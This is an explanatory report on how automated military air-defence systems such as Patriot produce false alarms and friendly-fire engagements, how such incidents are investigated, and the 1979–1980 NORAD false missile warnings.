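# Investigating false alarms and mistaken engagements by automated military systems

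## How automated systems decide that something is a threat

Automated military systems combine sensors and computers to find objects such as aircraft and missiles, identify them and, in some cases, fire at them. Armed forces use them to defend ships, bases and cities, and to warn governments of a missile attack. A false alarm occurs when such a system reports a threat that does not exist. A mistaken engagement occurs when a crew, or the system itself, fires at a friendly or harmless object. Since 1979, these errors have included false warnings of nuclear attack and the destruction of airliners and friendly jets. Sometimes the system was wrong, and sometimes people misread correct data. To determine which happened, an investigator must find where the error entered, and it helps to know the steps between a radar echo and a launch.

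The US Army's Patriot, which defends against aircraft and missiles, is a good example because the Army has published a fair amount about it. According to the Army manual chapter *Patriot Air Defense System*, a firing battery consists mainly of one radar, a crew control station and eight launchers, and a battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries.

### One radar contact, from echo to launch

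The U.S. Army (2020) divides an engagement into surveillance, detection, tracking and identification, threat evaluation and weapons assignment, firing, and assessment of the result. Suppose a friendly fighter is flying home towards an air base that a Patriot battery defends.

The radar sends out pulses and picks up their echoes. The delay of an echo gives the range, and the direction of the beam gives the bearing. Birds, rain, hills and other radars also produce signals in the receiver, so the software discards anything below a set strength. Raising this threshold reduces the interference that can be mistaken for an aircraft, but a small or low-flying object may then never appear.

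A single radar echo gives an object's position and little else. Software joins successive echoes into a track, the stored record of one object's position, speed, height and, later, its assigned identity. When two aircraft cross paths, the software can attach the next echo to the wrong track, leaving each aircraft with the other's history. A speed or height calculated from a few poor echoes can be badly wrong, and every later step uses those numbers.

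A second radar, on a ship or another aircraft, may also be tracking the fighter. The software compares the two reports and merges them if the positions and speeds agree closely enough. If one radar is slightly out of alignment, the match fails and the software shows the fighter as two tracks. The crew may then see a friendly aircraft with an unknown one beside it. The software can also make the opposite error and merge two real objects into one track.

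The next steps are classification, which means judging what kind of object it is, and identification, which means judging whose it is. Official usage blurs the two. The Army counts nationality as part of classification, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017), since replaced by a 2023 edition, uses "classification" for the result of identification. Investigators do better to keep the two separate, because mistaking a jet for a missile is a different error from mistaking a friend for an enemy. The first error can lead almost automatically to the second, since nobody expects a ballistic missile falling on the base to be friendly.

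Air defenders identify aircraft in two broad ways. Positive identification relies on physical evidence, such as where the aircraft took off, what it looks like or how it answers a radio challenge. Procedural identification relies on behaviour. An aircraft that keeps to the agreed routes and heights counts as friendly, and one that strays may count as hostile if nothing else identifies it. But a pilot may stray for innocent reasons, such as damage to the aircraft or an out-of-date route card. On Patriot, and on ships with the US Navy's Aegis air-defence system, software can identify aircraft with no person involved. The Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that this saves time in a crowded sky but warn that it can lead to friendly fire or protect an enemy aircraft by labelling it friendly. They give a similar warning about assigning one aircraft's identity to others flying in formation with it, which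 they compare to "guilt by association".

Software then estimates what each object is heading for and when it would arrive, and ranks the tracks by urgency. This step compounds earlier errors. If the system has mislabelled a fighter as a missile, the software computes an impact point for it, and if the jet is descending towards its own runway, that point is on the base.

The crew sees a symbol, a track number and a few figures on the display. The symbol for a hostile missile often looks the same whether the evidence for that classification was overwhelming or marginal. A tired operator can also read the wrong line or mistake one track number for another.

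Whether the crew may fire depends on who holds the authority and on the weapons control status in force. Under "weapons hold", a crew fires only in self-defence or on a direct order. Under "weapons tight", it fires only at tracks identified as hostile. Under "weapons free", it may fire at any track not identified as friendly, which can include a friendly aircraft that fails to identify itself. After launch, Patriot's radar keeps a two-way link with the missile and guides it towards the object. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on the system for more than 35 years, notes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that an operator can still abort the missile in flight. The operator has only seconds to do so because the missile and the object are moving so fast.

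### IFF and datalinks

Identification friend or foe (IFF) is a radio system in which an interrogator transmits a coded challenge and a transponder on the other aircraft answers it. A valid answer is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, particularly in the newer military version, Mode 5, where encryption makes a reply hard to fake.

A missing reply is much weaker evidence than a valid one. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, describes Mode 5 as a way to identify friendly platforms that carry a transponder and are in line of sight; identifying enemies and neutrals takes other techniques. A friendly aircraft may fail to answer because its transponder is broken or has the wrong code loaded, a hill blocks the signal, or the interrogator is faulty. Airliners have no military codes. Pilots also switch their transponders off on purpose, Asia Times reports, because a reply could reveal them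 to the enemy. One interviewee in that article says the working rule is to require both a "lack of friendly" and a "positive hostile" before firing.

The equipment has improved. A Pentagon test report, *Mark XIIA Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) Mode 5*, recorded false targets, swapped tracks and poor reliability in 2009. Three years later testers rated the system "Effective and Suitable", according to the US Navy (NAVAIR) announcement *Navy marks friend, foe identification system milestone*. These improvements do not help identify an aircraft whose transponder is off.

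A datalink provides information without a challenge and a reply. The main US datalink is Link 16, which some NATO countries and Japan also use. Aircraft, ships and ground units use it to report their own positions and identities, in time slots allotted by a network controller, and to share their sensor tracks. The Patriot crew can then compare its own radar track with the position the fighter reports. The US Navy has a separate network that combines radar data from several ships and aircraft into a single picture precise enough to aim weapons.

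The data links between units have gaps. Link 16 radios need a line of sight unless a relay or a satellite gateway extends their range, and the U.S. Army notes that the network must be planned in advance. In the units that the older *Patriot Air Defense System* describes, a battery had only an internal link to its battalion, which held the connections to everyone else. A battery that lost touch with its battalion also lost most of the wider picture. Links can also spread mistakes. If one ship labels the fighter hostile, other units on the network may receive the label, and the same symbol on several screens can look like independent confirmation.

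### Rules, thresholds and base rates

Patriot and other systems of its generation classify tracks using written rules. People set limits for speed, height and trajectory, and the software labels whatever falls inside them a "ballistic missile". An engineer can later find the rule that produced a label. Hawley calls Patriot's algorithms "brittle", meaning that they cannot reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. Developers of a learned classifier instead collect examples with known labels, such as images or radar traces, and a training program adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its outputs mostly match the labels. The classifier can pick up patterns too subtle for anyone to write down, but no line of code gives the reason for a particular answer. Its accuracy also depends on how closely the examples resemble what it meets in use. A difference between the two, called distribution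 shift, can cause errors with no outward sign. In Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, Kelsey Atherton quotes the researcher Arthur Holland Michel as saying that a battlefield will always vary more than the limited data used to build and check such systems.

With either method, somebody has to choose a threshold, the value at which the label changes. The system can make two kinds of error. In a false positive, it reports a threat where there is none or labels a harmless or friendly object as hostile. In a false negative, it misses a real threat. How often each occurs depends partly on the base rate, the share of real threats among all the objects the system observes.

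In a hypothetical example, a radar observes 1,000 friendly aircraft and 10 missiles, so the base rate of missiles is about 1 per cent. The software labels anything faster than a set speed as a missile. Most missiles are faster than most aircraft, but their speed ranges overlap (a fast jet can outrun a slow cruise missile), and the radar's speed measurements contain errors.

| Speed limit | Missiles flagged | Missiles missed | Aircraft flagged | Alarms that are real |
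|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 m/s | 8 | 2 | 5 | 8 of 13 |
| 400 m/s | 10 | 0 | 50 | 10 of 60 |

Lowering the limit catches the last two missiles but also flags 45 more aircraft as threats. As long as the ranges for missiles and aircraft overlap, no setting can prevent both missed missiles and false alarms. Better information can, such as more accurate radar readings or a second measurement like height.

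The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error would do, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff leave the choice to the commander. They say that against a large simultaneous attack, perhaps with weapons of mass destruction, it may be necessary to accept less certain identification and more friendly fire to reduce the risk that a "leaker" (an attacker that gets past the defenses) reaches its target.

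The base rate matters just as much and is easier to overlook. At the lower limit in the table, five alarms in six are false, although the software mislabels only 5 per cent of the aircraft. If there were 100 missiles in the same sky, the same software would give 100 true alarms and 50 false ones. How far a crew should trust an alarm therefore depends on what is flying that day, which cannot be learned from the software's test scores. The same is true of a missing IFF reply. If one friendly aircraft in 20 fails to answer, 1,000 friendly aircraft produce 50 silent tracks, while 10 silent enemies produce 10. Over Iraq in 2003, the proportion of friendly aircraft was far higher than in this example.

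### How many seconds there are

"High tempo" means that objects arrive faster than people can check them. A crew could sort 60 alarms by hand if it had an hour, but an object 60 km away that closes at 300 metres per second, about the speed of a fast jet, arrives in 200 seconds. At 1,500 metres per second, a plausible speed for a short-range ballistic missile, it arrives in 40 seconds.

The crew does not have all of that time, because the interceptor must fly out and meet the object at a safe distance. Call the detection range *R*, the distance of the intercept *d*, the object's speed *v* and the interceptor's average speed *u*. The time left for a decision is

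*t* = (*R* − *d*)/*v* − *d*/*u*

To intercept a target 10 km out with an interceptor that averages 1,000 metres per second, the crew has about 157 seconds to launch against the jet and about 23 seconds to launch against the missile. Forming a stable track takes several of those 23 seconds, and the crew loses more if it has to ask a headquarters for permission. If six missiles arrive at once, the crew has less than four seconds for each.

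### Firing modes and the person who watches

Hawley considers ballistic missile engagements too complex and too short for people to take a direct part in each step, and the firing modes reflect that. In manual mode, people do most or all of the work. In semi-automatic mode, the computer detects, tracks, labels and recommends, but the weapon does not fire unless an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. If the software labels a friendly fighter a threat and the operator does nothing, whether from doubt, distraction or lack of time, the battery shoots the fighter down in automatic mode but holds fire in semi-automatic mode.

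The names of the modes can be misleading. Atherton, citing the Army's manual, reports that Patriot crews may now engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in "manual" mode. In that mode the computer still detects and tracks targets, but a person decides whether to fire, which is close to what Hawley calls semi-automatic. Crews can choose the mode for ballistic missiles and for anti-radiation missiles, which home on a radar's signal, and they typically choose automatic. A track's classification therefore helps determine how much human checking it receives, and a fighter misclassified as one of these missiles can end up being handled in automatic mode, which involves the least checking.

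A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a US system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, in more cluttered and ambiguous airspace, where it is more likely to misclassify or misidentify objects. Hawley complains that the automatic mode gave operators few chances to influence the software's choices.

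Engineers call the crew's job in automatic mode supervisory control, meaning that the machine does the work while a person watches and may intervene. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, reproduce the engineer Thomas Sheridan's ten-level scale of automation. At level five the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves, which roughly matches semi-automatic fire. At level six the operator has a limited time to veto, which roughly matches automatic fire. This one step changes the work a lot, because someone who only watches has less to do from moment to moment and loses touch with the situation more easily. Major General Michael Vane, in an email that Hawley quotes, described the problem as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley and colleagues cite research in which even motivated people struggled to attend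 to a mostly quiet display for more than about half an hour.

In that minute, the easiest course is to accept what the screen shows. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Drawing on work by the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, Hawley and colleagues explain that relying on automated decisions can make people less attentive to sources that contradict those decisions. For the fighter, such a source might be a position report over Link 16, or a stretch of level flight that no ballistic missile would show. A good record makes the bias worse, since every correct alarm gives the crew another reason to skip the check. Distrust is also risky, because in a mass missile attack, operators who insist on examining every track may run out of time while they still have missiles to fire.

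## How a mistaken engagement is investigated

After a crew shoots down a friendly or civilian aircraft, several inquiries may open at once. They differ in who orders them, whether they can compel testimony and whether they can assign blame. These differences affect how frankly witnesses speak and how much the public learns.

### The kinds of inquiry

| Inquiry | Who orders it | What it can compel | Can it blame? | What the public sees |
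|---|---|---|---|---|
| US command investigation | A military commander | Attendance of service members, who need not incriminate themselves | Yes | Often a redacted report |
| US safety investigation | Usually the service with the greatest loss | Access to military evidence | No | Facts, but rarely the analysis |
| Board of inquiry (in the UK, now a service inquiry) | A commander or, for UK safety cases, an independent authority | In the UK, sworn testimony, including from civilians | Not in UK safety cases | In the UK, usually a redacted report |
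| Civil air accident investigation | The state where the aircraft came down | Evidence that the state's own law puts within reach | No | A final report |
| Legislative audit | A legislature or its audit office | Government records | It can criticise agencies but not punish people | A report, sometimes with a secret version |
| Scientific advisory panel | A senior defence official | Nothing | No | Sometimes only a summary |
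| Human-factors study | A commander or research agency | Nothing | No | Varies |

In the United States, friendly fire leads to at least two investigations. The 2019 version of the Department of Defense's *Mishap Notification, Investigation, Reporting, and Record Keeping* (2011) requires the combatant commander, who directs all US forces in a region, to convene a legal investigation. The service that suffered the greater loss normally runs a separate safety investigation. Nobody who works on the safety investigation may conduct the legal one.

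The legal investigation, often a command investigation, collects evidence for lawsuits, discipline and public release. According to *Command Investigations*, a Semper Admin Portal reference page for Marine administrators, a Navy or Marine Corps commander opens a preliminary inquiry and then signs an order naming an investigating officer and setting the scope and deadline. The standard deadline is 30 days, which the commander can extend. The U.S. Army requires the investigating officer to be senior to anyone the report may criticise. The officer can question service members but cannot subpoena civilians. A command investigation is quick and is led by someone who knows the work, but the commander who orders it may have approved the procedures that failed.

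A safety investigation exists only to prevent a recurrence. Its investigators may promise a witness confidentiality, but the Department of Defense requires them to make the promise explicitly, record it, and offer it only to witnesses who need it to speak frankly. The services may not use the resulting statement to discipline anyone, evaluate personnel or decide who pays damages. But the protection covers only what the witness tells the safety investigator. If a radar operator repeats the account to the command investigator, that second statement can support a charge. If safety investigators find that a crime helped cause the incident, they must suspend work until the authority that convened them decides whether to continue.

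Britain held boards of inquiry until October 2008, when service inquiries replaced them under *The Armed Forces (Service Inquiries) Regulations 2008*. For safety matters, the Director General of the Defence Safety Authority, a regulator within the Ministry of Defence, decides whether to hold one. According to the Defence Safety Authority's *DSA 01.4 Investigations*, these are the only service inquiries that begin outside a military chain of command. The panel usually has three members, under a president of about lieutenant colonel's rank, and professional accident investigators assist it. The panel takes evidence on oath and can apply to a judge for an order compelling a civilian to testify. For simpler cases, the Director General can choose a non-statutory inquiry, which lacks those powers and may have only one investigator. The ministry does not routinely publish non-statutory inquiries.

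If the aircraft was civil, Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, also applies. The state where the aircraft came down leads the investigation, and the states that registered, operated, designed and built it may send representatives. The sole aim is to prevent future accidents, and the lead state is expected to publish a final report, within a year if it can. Access to military evidence is the weak point, because Annex 13 gives investigators no way to seize a foreign army's radar recordings. If the lead state's own forces fired, its investigators must ask their own government for evidence it may prefer to withhold. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board, a civil agency, has first claim on the evidence when an accident involves both civil and military aircraft. Military members may help but have no part in deciding the probable cause.

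The remaining kinds of investigation usually come later and look at more than one event. Auditors at the Government Accountability Office, which works for the US Congress, can demand agency records and compare years of tests, budgets and unkept promises. The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts, can judge whether a design is sound, but it sees only what the Pentagon shows it. A human-factors study examines why trained people acted as they did. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) describes one such study, in which an Army general who already had the boards' findings wanted to know how the air-defence branch had reached a point where such errors were almost inevitable.

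### From recordings to recommendations

Investigators first secure the evidence that will disappear soonest. Under the British military aviation rule *Service Inquiries and Non-Statutory Inquiries*, a team deploys as soon as possible to secure "vulnerable and perishable evidence", including data from the aircraft and from air traffic control. From the unit that fired, the team needs the radar tracks, IFF challenges and replies, datalink messages, operators' key presses and voice recordings. It also needs the exact software version and settings. A battery that stays in action may overwrite its data within hours, and installing a software update may destroy the only working copy of the program that made the error.

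The next step is to interview the witnesses, who are most useful before they have compared stories or seen the recordings. A careful investigator separates them, asks each for an uninterrupted account and only then asks about particular moments. The investigator also needs to record when the witness learned each fact, because an operator who now knows that the aircraft was friendly may sincerely remember having doubts that nobody voiced at the time.

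The investigators then put everything on one timeline, which is difficult because the clocks disagree. Suppose a missile launch appears at 21:04:30 in a battery's radar log and at 21:04:22 on the radio recording, so the radar clock was eight seconds ahead. If the radar log shows a track changing from "unknown" to "hostile" at 21:04:15, the change happened at 21:04:07 on the radio's clock. The radio recording has the order to fire at 21:04:10, three seconds after the change, although the uncorrected times put the order first. The investigators can then ask whether three seconds was long enough for anyone to check the label.

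Recordings and memories often conflict. The data tapes from USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, showed the aircraft climbing when several of the crew remembered it descending. A witness can be wrong without lying, because stress and expectation distort memory. The recording can also be wrong, because it shows what the system calculated from its radar, which may differ from where the aircraft was. Investigators can check the aircraft's position against a second radar or its flight recorder, but none of these records shows where the operator was looking.

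Equipment tests can also mislead, because a transponder that fails on the bench may have broken in the crash, and one that passes may have an intermittent fault. Software is easier to test if the team saved the version in use at the time, because engineers can feed it the recorded radar data and see whether it produces the same label. Investigators could replay a learned classifier in much the same way. The team then reconstructs each operator's display, using the range scale, filters and open windows the operator had chosen. A track's height may have been in the computer but on a page that nobody had open.

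The investigation report should separate facts from judgements. In the format that Semper Admin Portal sets out for the Navy and Marine Corps, findings of fact come first, then opinions, then recommendations, with the evidence attached. For example, "The operator pressed the firing key at 21:04:14" is a finding, while "The operator had enough information to hold fire" is an opinion. Another expert could accept every finding and still reject that opinion.

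A lawyer checks the draft, and the commander who ordered the investigation may then approve it, change it, send it back or reject it. A superior with a wider view can catch mistakes but can also remove criticism of headquarters, so readers need both the original opinions and the commander's response. British rules on changes are stricter. The main organisations involved may comment on a service inquiry's provisional report only to correct errors of fact, although the Director General must endorse the report before it becomes final. The final report typically reaches the armed forces about a year after the inquiry began, but panels can issue urgent safety recommendations earlier.

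In Britain, each recommendation has a named owner, who must show evidence of progress to the Defence Accident Investigation Branch. Only the Director General can close a recommendation from one of the authority's service inquiries. Under the British rule, a recommendation should preferably state the effect wanted and leave the owner to find the solution. In the United States, when an accident involves more than one service, the Department of Defense instructs each to track its recommendations to completion. The department also assigns Joint Forces Command to keep a shared database of the causes of friendly fire. The Pentagon disbanded that command in August 2011, two months after issuing the instruction, but the command still has the job in the 2019 version.

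### Explaining the error

The simplest explanation of an accident is a chain of events, in which the radar mislabels a track, the operator accepts the label and the missile hits a friendly jet. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013) sets out several of the objections to this method made by Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. One is that investigators tend to stop at the operator, because it is hard to find an event that made a person decide something. Another is that they look for a part that failed, although accidents can happen when every part works as designed.

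The psychologist James Reason described an organisation's defences as layers, like slices of Swiss cheese. Each layer, such as design, training, procedures or the crew's own checks, has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Reason called errors by the people at the controls "active failures" and older weaknesses, such as poor training, "latent conditions". The U.S. Air Force takes a similar approach and codes human error at individual, supervisory and organisational levels. This coding is compulsory for the most serious accidents. The Air Force tells investigators to do the analysis before choosing the codes, because a checklist can otherwise determine what they find. Reason's model helps investigators look beyond the operator, but it is less good at showing how the layers affect one another, as when reliable software leads a crew to check less.

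Sidney Dekker, a specialist in human error whose general approach Hawley's team followed, assumes that people do what makes sense to them, given their goals, their knowledge and what they are paying attention to. An investigator who finds that the operator failed to notice the height must therefore establish which display showed it, what else the operator was doing and what the operator expected to see. This approach can make almost any action look reasonable, including a reckless one, so a useful check is to put other qualified operators through the reconstructed situation. If most of them also fire, the cause probably lies in the situation rather than in one person's carelessness.

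Dekker's method is partly a defence against hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once we know it. In experiments in the 1970s, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of historical events and told some of them how the events had ended. Those people rated the reported ending as more likely than others did, even when Fischhoff asked them to answer as if they did not know it. Investigators always know the outcome, but they can reduce the bias by examining the whole shift and not just the fatal minute. If the height readings had jumped about on dozens of harmless tracks that night, one more odd reading was a much weaker warning than it now appears. Investigators can also show the evidence to experts who have not heard the outcome.

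Leveson's model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a problem of control. A system has safety constraints, such as "the battery must not fire at friendly aircraft". People and software at several levels enforce these constraints by sending instructions down and getting information back. Each controller relies on a picture of the situation, called a process model, and accidents most often happen when that picture is wrong. CAST (Causal Analysis based on STAMP) is the procedure for applying STAMP to an accident. McCarthy lists nine steps in it.

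In an invented case, a battery that guards a coastal base shoots down the base's own cargo drone, which has no transponder. The drone left 40 minutes late because of a repair. Its operators told headquarters, which corrected the flight schedule, but the battery gets the schedule only at the start of a shift. The battery's software labels any unscheduled aircraft "unknown", and standing orders require the crew to telephone headquarters before firing at one. The radar picks up the drone 5 km away, flying at 50 metres per second. The crew has to fire before the drone comes within 2 km, which leaves 60 seconds. A call to headquarters normally takes 90 seconds, and after 55 seconds with no answer, the crew fires.

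1. **System and hazard.** The system includes the battery, the drone unit and headquarters. The hazard is that the battery fires at a friendly aircraft.
2. **Safety constraints.** The battery must know about every friendly flight, and the crew must not fire at an unknown aircraft before headquarters has checked it.
3. **Control structure.** Headquarters directs both units. The drone unit can report a delay upwards, but nothing carries that report down to the battery in the middle of a shift.
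4. **Events.** These are the late take-off, the "unknown" label, the unanswered call and the launch.
5. **Physical level.** The radar, the software and the telephone all worked as designed, so there is no broken part to replace.
6. **Higher levels.** The crew had a schedule with no friendly flight at that hour. The duty officer had the right schedule but no instruction to pass on changes, and was on the only telephone line.
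7. **Coordination.** The drone unit assumed that headquarters would warn the battery. Headquarters assumed that the crew would call.
8. **Change over time.** When the base wrote its orders, the radar could see 10 km, which gave the crew 160 seconds. A new warehouse then blocked half of that range, and nobody reviewed the orders.
9. **Recommendations.** The base should send schedule changes to the battery at once, move the radar and recalculate the available time whenever the radar's view changes.

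An investigator working from the chain of events might have correctly concluded that the crew fired without clearance, and stopped there. CAST also shows that the crew could not get clearance in time. However, CAST produces a long list of contributing factors without ranking them. It also depends on access to senior people, and a fairly junior investigating officer may learn little from them.

Reports sometimes acknowledge an error and add that it "made no difference". This is a claim about what would have happened without the error, so it needs its own evidence. Suppose the drone crew's radar operator also wrongly reported that the drone was heading for the fuel depot. To show that this error made no difference, investigators would need evidence that the battery commander would have fired even if the report had been correct. The timeline might provide that evidence if the commander gave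 the order before the operator's report.

Investigators could test whether a wrong report affected the decision to fire by running a simulation with 20 crews who hear the correct report and 20 who hear the wrong one. If 15 crews fire in each group, the wrong report may still have mattered. With groups this small, the true difference could be about 27 percentage points in either direction, and crews in a simulator expect to be attacked. Investigators also have to test errors together. If the "unknown" label and the false heading were each enough to make the commander fire, correcting only one would change nothing, and investigators could dismiss both errors even though correcting both would have saved the drone.

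### Candour, discipline and secrecy

All of these methods depend on honest witnesses, and a witness who fears punishment has a reason to leave things out. In 2016 the High Court in London refused to give police the statements a pilot had made to civil air accident investigators. Mr Justice Singh warned of a "serious and obvious 'chilling effect'" on future witnesses. According to The Mobility Forum's *The DoD Safety Privilege*, the US Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 1984 when it protected confidential statements to military safety investigators from release under the Freedom of Information Act.

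The case for discipline is also strong, because people may have died and some mistakes are reckless or criminal. Armed forces that never punish such conduct will lose the trust of the public and of their own pilots. Bereaved families also have a claim to the evidence. The Defence Safety Authority (2022) proposed stronger protection for testimony to its service inquiries, but acknowledged that this could obstruct coroners, who have a legal duty to investigate deaths and might have to go to the High Court for information.

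Britain has not resolved the matter. As the authority described the law in 2022, a court or disciplinary hearing could not use a witness's evidence to a service inquiry against that witness, except in a perjury case. But the police could seize the evidence and use it to guide their investigation. The authority wanted the police to need a court order to obtain it, as they do for evidence held by civil accident investigators. The clause list of the *Armed Forces Bill 2026* (2026), which was before the House of Lords in June, contains nothing on service inquiries.

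It is unclear how much witnesses' candour depends on confidentiality. The NTSB does not promise confidentiality. According to the U.S. Air Force's *AFI91-206(I)* (2004), its witnesses may bring a lawyer, and relevant parts of their testimony go into the public record. American civil investigators still explain accidents, which suggests that openness need not ruin an inquiry, though airline pilots, unlike military crews, do not face courts martial. The American military's two separate investigations are a reasonable compromise, but the safety team may learn the most about why the crew fired, and the public is least likely to read its analysis.

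Secrecy about the weapons themselves is a separate problem. An enemy who knew a battery's speed limits for missiles, or the places where its IFF fails, could exploit them. Allies may also stop sharing evidence with a country that cannot protect it. But crews on similar systems, outside engineers and legislators cannot learn from a report they never see. For example, the full Defense Science Board report on Patriot is classified, although a summary is public. As of late November, the Pentagon had not released its inquiry into the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

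Partial release is possible. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) announced the publication of a friendly-fire investigation less than a year after the shootdown. The Department of Defense allows the release of protected safety reports once a safety centre has removed the names, date, place and anything else that identifies the event. This works only for obscure accidents, because a famous one remains recognisable whatever is removed. The report on a famous accident therefore has to stay closed, and the ordinary rule for releasing historical findings applies only after 30 years.

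## The false missile warnings at NORAD, 1979–1980

The North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US and Canadian command, ran a centre inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado that watched for missile attacks. On 9 November 1979, and again on 3 and 6 June 1980, its computers sent out false warnings of Soviet attacks. Bomber crews started their engines on both June dates. One airborne command post took off in November and another on 3 June. Officers recognised each warning as false within minutes. Two reviews of these events and many declassified memos are public, so readers can compare the official explanations with what officials told each other at the time.

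### How the warning centre worked

The system depended on two kinds of sensor. Satellites would detect the heat of a missile's motor shortly after launch, and radars would then pick up the missile itself, according to the US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. Something that fools a heat sensor is unlikely to fool a radar as well. An intercontinental missile would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and one fired from a submarine could take much less.

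NORAD's computers analysed the data and sent the results to three other command posts. These were the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which controlled the bombers; the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon; and a backup centre in Maryland. The satellites and the Pave Paws radars, which watched for submarine-launched missiles, also sent their data directly to all four posts, so officers outside Colorado could compare NORAD's results with the sensor data.

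When a sensor picked up something unusual, duty officers at the four posts held a "missile display conference". If a threat seemed possible, a "threat assessment conference" brought in senior officers and started the first steps to protect US forces. A "missile attack conference" would have included the president. Hart and Goldwater counted the conferences up to 30 June 1980:

| Conference | 1979 | First half of 1980 |
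|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

None of the 147 possible threats was an attack, so an officer who assumed that an alarm was false had always been right. The table also omits false messages that NORAD's own computers and communications equipment created. The routine conferences concerned things the sensors had detected or changes to the sensors themselves, and NORAD kept no records of its own false messages before June 1980. Its spokesmen could only estimate two or three a year. Totals also depend on what counts as a false alarm. Brzezinski (1978), in *Questions From Your NMCC Visit*, told President Carter that there had been seven since 1960.

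### 9 November 1979: test data on the live display

NORAD was then developing a new computer system, the 427M, and tested its software on the equipment that also handled live warnings. Its staff had asked for a separate test computer, but *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012) reports that the request failed for "lack of funds". Data from a test simulating a large Soviet attack crossed into the live warning display, and the system automatically forwarded the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive calls this a distortion, because the test software was running as intended and it is unexplained how its output reached the live display.

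Defense Secretary Harold Brown described the response in a report to Carter, included in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979) by William Odom, military assistant to national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski. NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the warning was false, and a Pentagon officer convened a threat assessment conference. Within about a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed contradictions. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars had detected no missiles and the satellites had detected no launches, though both were working normally.

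Brown wrote that officers had conclusively judged the warning false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that eight minutes passed from when the data first appeared until NORAD assessed that no attack was under way. The two intervals may have different endpoints.

By then ten fighters had taken off, and so had the aircraft from which the president would command forces in a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard. Kimball (2019) writes that US bomber and missile forces went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that nobody had ordered a higher alert for any nuclear force. Although Brown had a reason to be reassuring, his report is probably the better evidence because it was classified and written within two weeks of the event.

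A NORAD review board, similar to an aircraft accident board, then spent four months investigating the cause. After a last test on 14 February 1980, the board still could not reproduce the failure. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), left open whether the cause was human error, computer error or both. Yet Brown had already assured Carter in November that the incident could not recur, because nobody could now connect the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned. The precaution was sensible, but nobody had explained the fault it was meant to prevent.

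### June 1980: stray twos

The June alarms came from messages that NORAD sent continuously to the other command posts to check its communication lines. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, but with zeros in place of the missile counts. A small computer assembled them using results from the main computer. When one of its chips malfunctioned, some of the zeros changed to twos at random. "000" could become "002" or "200", and screens at the command posts displayed the number as missiles.

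No program compared the outgoing message with the main computer's results. NORAD's display received its data by another route, so the staff in Colorado saw no missiles while Strategic Air Command's displays showed an attack.

The first sign came on 28 May, when 2,020 missiles appeared on SAC's screen for six seconds and nobody took any action. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo from Brown to Carter, gives the times for the longer alarm on 3 June, which began at about 2:26 a.m. in Washington:

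| Minutes after the first false display | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's screen shows 2 missiles, and soon 200 |
| Under 2 | SAC orders bomber crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 6 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen begins to show 200 |
| 32 | The threat assessment conference ends |
| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

SAC telephoned NORAD early on and learned that NORAD had no sign of a launch. SAC's screen cleared, and the crews shut down their engines but stayed in their aircraft. Then the false counts returned. At one point the Pentagon's screen showed 220 intercontinental missiles, all of which had supposedly landed already.

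According to Hart and Goldwater, the Pentagon duty officer called the threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But a conference of that kind triggered precautions, and the Pacific Command prepared its airborne command post for take-off. The aircraft left after NORAD had confirmed that there was no attack. In the NORAD talking paper *3/6 June False Indications*, Budura (1980) adds that the Atlantic Command wrongly reported signs of submarine-launched missiles during the conference.

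In *False Missile Alerts*, Brown (1980) told Carter that the right people had recognised that the data were false within two or three minutes. That may well be true, but standing everyone down took another half hour.

The best-known story about these alarms probably dates from 3 June 1980. Robert Gates, later defense secretary, recalled in a memoir that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report an attack by some 250 missiles. Odom called again to raise the number to 2,200, then a third time, a minute before Brzezinski meant to telephone Carter, to say that other warning systems showed no launches. Gates blamed exercise tapes, which caused the November 1979 alarm, so the National Security Archive dated the call to that month. Kimball dates it to 3 June, which fits the time of the call. The June alarm came from a fault that turned zeros into twos, which could explain the figure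 of 2,200 but not 250.

NORAD next installed software meant to catch the error if it recurred. It also set up its computers as they had been on 3 June, hoping to reproduce the fault and find it. At 3:38 p.m. on 6 June the fault recurred, the new software failed to stop it, and false attack warnings appeared at SAC and the Pentagon. Bomber crews started their engines again. NORAD immediately reported that it had no confidence in the warning, and SAC ended its alert after 17 minutes. A test on live equipment had also caused the false alarm seven months earlier.

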